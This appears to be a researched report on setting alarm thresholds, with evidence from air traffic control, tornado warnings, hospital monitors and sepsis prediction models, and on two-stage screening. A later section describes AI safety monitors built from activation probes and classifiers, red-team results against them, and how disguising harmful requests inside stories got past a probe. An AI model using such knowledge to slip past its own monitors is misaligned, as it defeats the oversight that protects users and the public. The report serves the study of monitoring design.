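Air traffic controllers receive conflict alerts when two aircraft seem about to come too close to each other, and many of these alerts are unnecessary. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US centres that handle aircraft between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system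 over 11 months and judged 313 of them false.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers do not respond to most alerts. This does not show that they ignore real danger, because many of the alerts were very brief. The estimate of nuisance alerts by Friedman-Berg and colleagues can't show whether they do either, because it used controllers' responses to help decide which alerts were a nuisance.

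A better test is whether controllers who get more false alerts respond less often, or more slowly, to real ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these unanswered alerts were real or that controllers responded later.

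Controllers were already watching the traffic and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert, so the alert was a backup for their own judgement. When a conflict was harder to picture from the radar, they relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), compared five facilities and found that aircraft came too close no more often where a larger share of alerts was false.

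This is strong evidence that trained people can tolerate many false alerts. But about half of the alerts were real and controllers had their own view of the danger, so the evidence does not show how people would respond to a monitor whose alarms were 98% false. A small number of ignored real alerts could also be hard to detect among 495.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals 1 minus the positive predictive value and differs from the false-alarm rate.

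Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in tornado deaths and injuries. Using tornadoes up to 2004, they compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The harm from more false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer warnings. They concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

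The evidence is indirect, because nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) therefore asked people what they had done, within a month of each event, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. If false alarms made people respond less, it was apparently not because they knew roughly how often warnings were wrong.

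*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find the effect in a larger survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in people's counties did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

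An effect may have been hard to detect in this survey because few participants had experienced mostly accurate warnings. On average, about 87% of warnings in their counties had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what people would do if warnings became much more accurate. It also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done.

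Unlike with laboratory alarms, people may never learn that a tornado warning was false. The students in Berlin heard a buzzer after each mistake during practice, but according to Trainor and colleagues, the National Weather Service has no mechanism for telling the public that a warning was a false alarm. People also define false alarms differently. A warning is officially false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area, but some people who live nearby consider this a near miss.

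The National Weather Service has nevertheless moved towards a higher threshold. After tornadoes killed more than 250 people in Alabama on 27 April 2011, its Birmingham office looked for ways to get more people to heed warnings. The office cut its false-alarm rate by 31%, according to its report *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*. Nationally, false-alarm ratios have fallen since 2012, but forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. A specialist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* says that forecasters have changed their threshold but are no more or less skilled than before. Whether the change saves lives depends on how strong the cry-wolf effect is, and studies disagree about that.

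### Why some people keep responding

These settings differ most clearly in whether people have their own evidence of danger. Controllers have radar, the student pilots had a traffic display, and students in Manzey and colleagues' later experiments could check whether an alarm was correct. When people have such evidence, a false alarm wastes a little time but doesn't force them to choose between obeying the machine and ignoring it. The students who ignored the most alarms could judge them only by how often the machine had been wrong.

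Workload also matters, since even people who could check the alarms began to ignore them when they had a third task. Staff on a hospital ward may therefore be more likely to ignore alarms than staff in a control room with few other tasks. The consequences of each error should matter too, though the Berlin experiments did not vary them. A family may take shelter after a tornado warning that is probably false, because sheltering takes a few minutes and ignoring a real one could kill them.

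Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring a response to every alarm when people cannot check whether alarms are real and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots are already required to respond this way to the system that warns of an imminent collision. If more than half of the alarms are real and nobody can check them, the researchers suggest automating the response, because people would follow nearly all of the alarms anyway.

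An operator can calculate whether its staff have time to check every alarm. At a threshold of 2, the monitor in the worked example raises about 232 alarms a week. If each check takes ten minutes, that is about 39 hours of work, roughly one full-time job. At a threshold of 1, the checks would take about 266 hours, enough work for almost seven people. If only one person were available, most alarms at the lower threshold would go unchecked, and that person would probably catch fewer unsafe states than at a threshold of 2.

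## What do hospital monitors show about warnings and alarm burden?

Hospitals have used low alarm thresholds for decades, on wards where staff have many other duties. The simplest monitors have limit alarms, which sound when one vital sign leaves a fixed range. A limit close to the normal range is a low threshold, because a small change in the patient can set off the alarm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, studied five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. The standard limits were 50 and 130 beats a minute for heart rate and 90% for oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood is carrying.

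Early warning scores combine several vital signs. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes the one used at a Dutch hospital. A patient gets no points for breathing 9 to 14 times a minute, one for 15 to 20, two for 21 to 29, and three for 30 or more. Heart rate, temperature and blood pressure add points in the same way. Nurses there calculate the total at least three times a day. They call a doctor if it reaches 3 and an emergency team if it reaches 5.

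### How many alarms need no action?

Writers on hospital safety often repeat that 80% to 99% of alarms are false or unimportant. Fernandes, Miles and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments*, attribute this range to "informed estimates". The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, says in its 2013 warning, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention. That figure comes from a 2011 article from a medical technology association, not from a study that counted alarms.

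Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that the share of alarms that called for action ranged from less than 1% to 36% across studies. The studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average.

Much of the variation comes from how studies define a false alarm. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed patients in a children's hospital and judged whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable. An alarm was valid if the monitor had measured the patient's condition correctly. It was actionable if it was valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Drew and colleagues checked only whether the patient really had the abnormal heart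 rhythm that the monitor reported.

| Setting | Alarms judged | What counts as a false or needless alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive care (Drew and colleagues) | 12,671 | The reported heart rhythm was absent | 89% |
| Children's intensive care (Bonafide and colleagues) | 1,014 | The measurement was wrong | 24% |
| The same alarms | 1,014 | Nobody needed to act | 87% |
| Children's ward (Bonafide and colleagues) | 1,431 | The measurement was wrong | 61% |
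| The same alarms | 1,431 | Nobody needed to act | 99% |

In children's intensive care, most alarms were therefore accurate but unnecessary. A more accurate sensor would not have prevented them, although a higher threshold might have. Bonafide and colleagues were more likely to film patients with many alarms, so their percentages may not be typical of those units. In San Francisco, 93% of the 168 alarms that correctly detected a dangerous fast heart rhythm were also unnecessary, because the episodes were too short to need treatment.

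The San Francisco monitors produced 2.56 million alarms in 31 days for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Some patients had a long-standing irregular heartbeat that the staff already knew about, and the monitors kept issuing alarms for it.

### Do nurses respond more slowly after needless alarms?

Bonafide and colleagues used their recordings to test for alarm fatigue outside the laboratory. They observed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in when an alarm that might signal a serious problem sounded in a room without staff. They compared this time with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

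| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Ward: median response | Ward: time by which nurses had answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, responses became steadily slower. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses became much slower. In a statistical model fitted to all the response times, response time rose steadily in both places, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward.

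Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would a heavy workload. A child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be sicker than others, and the nurse may be busy with someone else. The nurse may also know that the child keeps kicking off a sensor. The study was too small to adjust for any of this, and the top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms.

In an adult-ward study reviewed by Paine and colleagues, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest. The researchers found no link between response time and the number of false alarms. These findings suggest that workload slowed the nurses' responses.

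Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a ward. Fewer than 1% of the alarms were actionable, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which suggests ordinary tiredness. Nurses answered alarms for a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, so they were evidently not treating all alarms as noise.

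Bonafide suggested that years of needless alarms may matter more than the past few hours of them. If so, comparing quiet and noisy periods would underestimate alarm fatigue, because every nurse in the study would already have it.

Slow or missing responses to alarms do not by themselves show that patients came to harm. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses on a children's unit did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they judged that no action was needed. Where 99% of alarms need no action, that judgment will usually be right. The danger lies in the rare alarms that do need action, and studies of this size include too few of them to measure that danger.

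### Deaths linked to alarms

The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems lists 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Both totals are probably too low, because hospitals do not report every case.

In one case from 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury. His heart rate rose and his oxygen level fell, and both changes set off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm indicated that he had stopped breathing. He had irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

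Too many false alarms were only one of the causes of these 98 incidents. In 36, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, and in 21 the settings were wrong. In 25, staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to, and in 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate. The Joint Commission also lists other factors, including too few staff, and calls alarm fatigue the most common of them.

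The reports can't show whether higher thresholds would save lives. Hospitals file reports only when alarms fail, so nobody can compare the deaths with the number of patients the same low thresholds saved. The Joint Commission warns against using its figures to estimate how often such incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common.

### Comparing thresholds on the same patients

Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial of two oxygen alarm thresholds in a surgical recovery room. Setting the alarm at 85% instead of the usual 90% cut the number of alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients then had a genuinely low oxygen level for more than a minute, compared with 2% at the usual setting. The extra alarms at 90% seem to have been useful, presumably because nurses answered them and corrected the problem early. Recovery-room nurses are usually close to their patients, so the result may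 not apply to a ward.

Van Rossum and colleagues compared thresholds for an early warning score. Patients recovering from stomach, oesophagus or hip surgery wore wireless sensors, whose readings the staff could not see. The researchers later calculated a score for each hour and worked out when alarms would have sounded. Their main analysis covered 46 patients, 14 of whom had a total of 15 complications. An alarm counted as an early warning if it came in the 24 hours before treatment for a complication began. It counted as false if it came earlier than that, after the treatment had ended, or in a patient without complications.

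| Source of the score | Threshold | Complications with an early warning (of 15) | Alarms per patient per day | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, hourly | 3 | 12 | 2.0 | 85% |
| Sensors, hourly | 5 | 10 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Nurses, about three times a day | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 54% |

A threshold of 4 gave early warning of between 10 and 12 complications. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 caught two more complications and added about 0.7 false alarms per patient per day. Over the whole study, that was roughly 90 more false alarms for each additional complication caught. On a ward with 30 patients, nurses would hear about 21 more false alarms a day.

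Chance may also explain many of the early warnings. If alarms came at random, averaging two a day, 86% of 24-hour periods would contain at least one. At 1.2 a day, 70% would. At those rates, the sensors gave early warning of 80% and 67% of complications, which is no better. Real alarms come in clusters, so chance would produce fewer apparent successes than this calculation suggests. Patients with complications also had higher average scores, 3.5 compared with 2.8, so the score contains some information. But van Rossum and colleagues acknowledge that many of the abnormal readings may have been unrelated to the complications.

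### Why the old thresholds fail with continuous readings

Hospitals chose the thresholds for early warning scores when nurses took readings every few hours. A monitor that takes a reading every minute checks a patient's score against the threshold 1,440 times a day instead of three. It raises alarms for brief changes, such as those from walking or coughing, that a nurse would rarely have caught. When van Rossum and colleagues calculated the score every minute, a threshold of 5 produced 31 alarms per patient per day, and a threshold of 3 produced up to 70.

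Most abnormal changes in vital signs soon pass. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) reviews a study that applied the limits of a standard early warning score to continuous readings from 716 patients. These limits produced a median of 137 alarms per patient per day. Removing faulty readings reduced the median to 101, and also requiring abnormalities to last for some time reduced it to 19.

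Sensors and nurses can also get different readings from the same patient. In the Dutch study, the sensors recorded on average 9.4 more breaths a minute than the nurses did, and an oxygen saturation about 2 percentage points lower. Suppose a nurse counts 14 breaths a minute and measures a saturation of 97%, for a score of 0. The sensors might record 23 breaths and 95%, for a score of 3. The patient would reach the threshold for calling a doctor without any change in condition. The researchers could not tell which readings were more accurate, but in either case a threshold chosen for one kind of measurement is wrong for the other.

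Itelman, Shlomai and colleagues (2022) reported an extreme case from Israel in *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Wearable Remote Patient Monitoring Device*. They analysed 217 patients whom doctors had judged to be at high risk. A chest sensor took readings every five minutes, and the researchers compared three alarm rules: a National Early Warning Score (NEWS) above 5, a set of local criteria, and a "wish list" of changes that the staff said they would want to know about.

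| Rule | Patients who got worse and had an alarm (of 24) | Other patients who had an alarm (of 193) | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 16 (67%) | 150 (78%) | 29 hours |
| Local criteria | 18 (75%) | 162 (84%) | 38 hours |
| Staff wish list | 24 (100%) | 193 (100%) | 40 hours |

The wish list gave the earliest warning and caught every patient who got worse, but only because it flagged everyone. Patients wore the sensor for 48 hours on average, so 40 hours of warning probably means that the alarm came soon after the sensor went on. The other two rules flagged a larger share of the patients who stayed stable than of those who got worse. Only 24 patients got worse, so that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either rule could tell the two groups apart. Changing the threshold would probably not fix this.

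Continuous monitoring may still help patients if staff use it well. Aagaard and colleagues report that no one has documented that NEWS affects illness or deaths when nurses take the readings by hand. They also report that after a Dutch hospital introduced continuous monitoring, unplanned transfers to intensive care fell from 3.4% to 2.3% of patients, although deaths did not change. In a US hospital, the odds of death or intensive care were 3.4 times as high for patients checked only occasionally as for similar patients monitored continuously. An effect that large suggests the two groups differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

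One ward in the review by Paine and colleagues monitored every patient's oxygen level, with a high threshold and a delay before each alarm, and had only four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. A general improvement in care is a less likely explanation because the study also followed other wards over the same period. However, the study can't show how much of the effect came from the high threshold and how much came from monitoring everyone.

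### Sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to set a low alert threshold. In 2018, Epic, which makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. By 2021, outside researchers had found that it performed poorly. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research on admitted patients found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the usual thresholds, and that 12% of its alerts were real.

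One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order adds little.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust this version using their own records, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. About 3% of the visits involved sepsis. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

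| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | False-alarm rate | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before sepsis criteria were met | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 29 | 12% | 26% | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 6% | 25% | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 4% | 20% | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

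The second version is a better detector. At the same true-positive rate, only 7% to 14% of the patients the first version flagged developed sepsis. But the thresholds range from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or raise far more false alarms than it expected.

The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients. They made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If they count as misses, the model warned of only about 42% to 54% of cases.

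### Counting alerts by patient or by score

These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A patient whose score stays high all day counts as one alert, and an alert several days before sepsis begins counts as correct. Wong and colleagues also measured how often sepsis began within four hours of a high score. This happened after only 2% to 4% of high scores, so staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 of them to find one such case.

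Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in three hospitals around Boston. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases. It raised 6 false alerts for each real one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately and looked eight hours ahead. The area under the ROC curve was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second.

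Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the alarm burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often have an early false alert, and the muting that follows silences alerts closer to when they need treatment.

The share of real alerts also depends on how researchers define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), 11.4% of alerts were real under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, but 6.8% and 5.9% were real under two others. The median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 4.5 hours.

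### Does an earlier alert help the patient?

An early alert may change nothing if doctors and nurses already suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore measured the time from the model's alert to the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, which is often high in sepsis. In the cases the model caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

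That lead may partly be an effect of the alerts. Staff could see them during the study, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert can be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. The number of sepsis cases stayed close to its earlier level in all four health systems, which suggests that the alerts did not create many new cases, but they could still have affected the timing. In the Boston hospitals, where nobody saw the model's alerts, the median warning came two hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues did not measure when clinicians there first suspected sepsis.

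The best threshold also depends on what clinicians already know. Suppose a missed case is 20 to 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the range Ratigan and colleagues assumed for hospital patients who get worse. An alert is then worthwhile if it has at least a 2% to 5% chance of being real, and most of the second version's alerts would probably qualify when counted by patient. But if staff would have started treatment just as soon without the alert in four out of five cases, the alerts prevent only a fifth as much harm, and the break-even chance rises to between 11% and 20%. Some of the health systems in the table would fall short of 20%.

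The evaluations by Wong and Tuttle measured how well the model detects sepsis, not whether its alerts save lives. Measuring the alerts' effect on survival requires comparing similar patients with and without them. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because a hospital that introduces alerts often trains its staff and adds nurses at the same time.

In a randomised trial published by Arabi and colleagues in 2024, wards in five Saudi Arabian hospitals switched on a simple electronic sepsis alert at randomly chosen times. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert than without it. Sepsis alerts can therefore save lives when staff act on them. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it does not show whether a lower threshold would have saved more patients or overwhelmed the nurses.

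## What can reduce false alarms without missing more warnings?

To reduce false alarms without missing more dangers, an operator needs more evidence about each case or a better way to use the evidence it already has. One option is a better detector, such as Fable 5's retrained biology classifier. An operator that must keep its current detector can add a second check, grade the alarms, wait to see whether a sign of danger persists, or adjust the threshold for each case.

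### Two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, a first check that uses few resources examines every case, and a second check that takes more time or resources examines only the cases the first one flags. The system raises an alarm only if both checks flag the case.

Suppose the monitor in the worked example has a threshold of 1, and a second check passes on 95% of its real alarms and 5% of its false ones. The monitor flags 8.4 unsafe states and 1,585 safe ones, and the second check passes on about 8 of the unsafe states and 79 of the safe ones. With a threshold of 2 and no second check, the monitor catches 5 unsafe states and raises 227 false alarms, so the two-stage system is better on both counts.

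This calculation assumes that the two stages make their errors independently. Their rates then multiply:

combined true-positive rate = T₁ × T₂

combined false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

The ratio T / F measures how strongly an alarm indicates danger, and it also multiplies across the stages. It is 5.3 for the first stage and 19 for the second, or about 100 for the pair. An alarm from the pair therefore raises the odds of danger from 1:999 to about 1:10.

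*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools that search for security holes, gives an example of a two-stage system in which 5% of cases are real. The first stage flags 90% of real cases and 30% of harmless ones. The second stage passes on 85% of the real cases it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage raises the share of alarms that are real from 14% to 57%, but lowers the share of real cases caught from 90% to 76.5%.

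### Why the first stage needs a low threshold

The second stage can only remove alarms, so it cannot catch anything the first stage misses. With a first-stage threshold of 2, even a perfect second check could catch at most 5 of the 10 unsafe states. The table shows the monitor from the worked example with the same second check at several first-stage thresholds.

| First-stage threshold | Cases needing a second check | Unsafe states caught (of 10) | False alarms |
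|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 232 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 1 | 1,593 | 8.0 | 79 |
| 0 | 5,005 | 9.3 | 250 |
| No first stage | 10,000 | 9.5 | 500 |

With a second check, lowering the first threshold from 2 to 1 adds only about 21 false alarms for each extra catch, compared with 398 without one. If a missed warning counts as much as 100 false alarms and second checks take no effort, the expected-cost rule would put the first threshold at about 0.68 instead of 2.15. The monitor and second check together would then catch 8.6 unsafe states with 124 false alarms, while the monitor alone catches 4.4 with 157. If each second check takes a tenth as much effort as dealing with a false alarm, the best first threshold is about 1.23.

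First-stage misses can make up a substantial part of a system's errors. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) ran three classifiers in sequence on 1,321 messages, and all three were right on 72% of them. The first classifier caused about a fifth of the errors, and improving the other two could not have corrected those errors.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

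Two-stage screening helps much less if both stages tend to make mistakes on the same states. Suppose the random errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the second check still catches 95% of all unsafe states and flags 5% of all safe ones. With a first threshold of 1, the two stages together would catch 8.2 unsafe states, slightly more than before, but would raise about 256 false alarms instead of 79.

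According to *Agentic Security*, two stages often make the same errors when both use the same family of language model with different instructions. The second stage should differ more substantially, for example by using a model from another company, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. An operator can test for shared errors by measuring the second check's false-alarm rate on the first stage's false alarms, which may be far higher than its rate on ordinary safe cases.

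### Cheap probes followed by a language model

AI companies use two-stage screening because checking every conversation with a second language model is expensive. A cheaper first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Google used this kind of probe on Gemini. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost.

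*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, a language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system refuses only if a weighted average of the two scores is high enough.

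Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Refusing everything above the probe's threshold would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

The table compares this system with three others. Paid testers tried to get past each one. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

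| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One large classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

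The second stage mainly reduced computation. The probe system used about a fortieth as much as the single large classifier but refused slightly more traffic. Part of the saving came from newer models and other engineering improvements. The last three systems had too few weaknesses to be ranked against each other, and the testers' questions and rewards changed between tests. The refusal percentages include correct refusals, so they are not false-alarm rates.

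Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all of them were trained on similar examples. In their tests, averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. A probe therefore seems to provide partly independent evidence, which a second stage needs.

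*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system Google tried for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which uses two thresholds. A request with a probe score below the lower threshold goes through, and one above the upper threshold raises an alarm. A language model judges only the requests in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

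Sending still more requests to the language model eventually made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more reliable at extreme scores. The best share of requests to send depends on how Google weighted the errors. Google counted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because harmful requests are very rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, one miss would count about as much as 100 false alarms under this weighting.

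A probe used as the first stage can miss disguised attacks. When another AI model hid harmful requests inside stories, the probe Google selected missed 42% of them at its usual threshold, while Flash missed 21%. An attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash, so that threshold has to be low enough to pass disguised requests on to Flash.

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents also starts with probes set to catch as much as possible, and the resulting alarms are then reviewed more closely.

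### Alarms that show how likely danger is

A graded alarm has more than one threshold, so people can see whether danger is possible or very likely. A yellow light might mean that a container could be faulty, and a red light that it almost certainly is. This requires no new evidence, because the monitor's score already contains the information that an ordinary alarm doesn't show.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested graded alarms on 44 students. The simulated chemical plant, the detector's d′ and the share of faulty containers were the same as in the Berlin comparison of thresholds, and the students again could not check the alarms. All three systems flagged the same 68 containers in every 100 and differed only in how they labelled them. The systems had two, three and four levels, counting silence as one. The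 estimates in the last two columns assume that students could not tell real alarms from false ones within a level.

| System | Average responses at each level | Faulty containers missed (of 30) | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 38 of 68 alarms (43% real) | 14 | 22 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red (88% real), 12 of 52 yellow (29% real) | 12 | 10 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 red (88% real), 12 of 18 amber (50% real), 1 of 34 yellow (18% real) | 10 | 9 |

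Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. Misses did not differ statistically significantly, although groups of about 15 students may have been too small to show a difference. Performance on the students' other task did not change.

The fourth level may have helped simply because students ignored nearly all of the yellow warnings, which made the four-level system work much like an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested this explanation, and the laboratory's later comparison of thresholds supports it, because students with a single high threshold missed fewer faulty containers than those with graded alarms.

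In a nuclear control-room simulation, graded alarms helped people decide which alarms to investigate. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), 60 students responded to alarms for two faults while controlling the flow and temperature of water. Half of the ordinary alarms were real. The graded alarms had three levels, and 90% of the stronger alarms and 10% of the weaker ones were real. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, students scored 0.92 at telling real alarms for the first fault from false ones with graded alarms, and 0.47 with ordinary alarms.

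Much of that difference was built into the test, because ordinary alarms all looked alike and students had no basis for judging them. Students' diagnoses after opening the instrument readings are better evidence. Their diagnosis score rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second, whose readings could be misleading. But students who ignored a weak warning about the first fault did not see its readings. They sometimes needed those readings to interpret an alarm about the second fault, and in those cases an ordinary alarm helped more.

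Graded alarms are less useful when danger is rare, unless each level has its own response. Suppose the monitor in the worked example gives a red alarm at 3 or above and a yellow warning between 1 and 3. About 11% of the red alarms would be real, but only about 0.4% of the yellow warnings. Yet the yellow warnings would include 6.8 of the 10 unsafe states and the red alarms only 1.6, so people who ignored the yellow warnings would miss most of the unsafe states. An operator could instead send yellow warnings to an automatic second check and only red alarms straight to a person.

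### Waiting for a sign of danger to last

A persistence rule requires the score to stay above the threshold for some time before the monitor raises an alarm. This removes false alarms caused by brief disturbances, such as a cough or a faulty reading. It can also work better than raising the threshold, because several moderately high scores in a row may be stronger evidence than one very high score.

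The table adds a persistence rule to the earlier comparison of thresholds for a lasting danger, again assuming independent errors at each check.

| Rule | Average checks between false alarms | Average checks to detect a lasting danger |
|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 2 | 44 | 2.0 |
| One score of at least 3 | 741 | 6.3 |
| Two scores in a row of at least 2 | 1,976 | 6.0 |

Requiring two scores of at least 2 produces fewer false alarms than a threshold of 3 and detects danger slightly sooner. But it raises the alarm four checks later, on average, than requiring a single score of at least 2. The CUSUM detector described earlier would need about 4 checks instead of 6 for the same frequency of false alarms, because it also uses how high each score is.

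Persistence rules do not help if errors last longer than the waiting time. A loose sensor may give the wrong reading for an hour, and a rule that waits 15 minutes will still raise a false alarm. Persistence rules are also unsuitable for dangers that develop faster than the waiting time.

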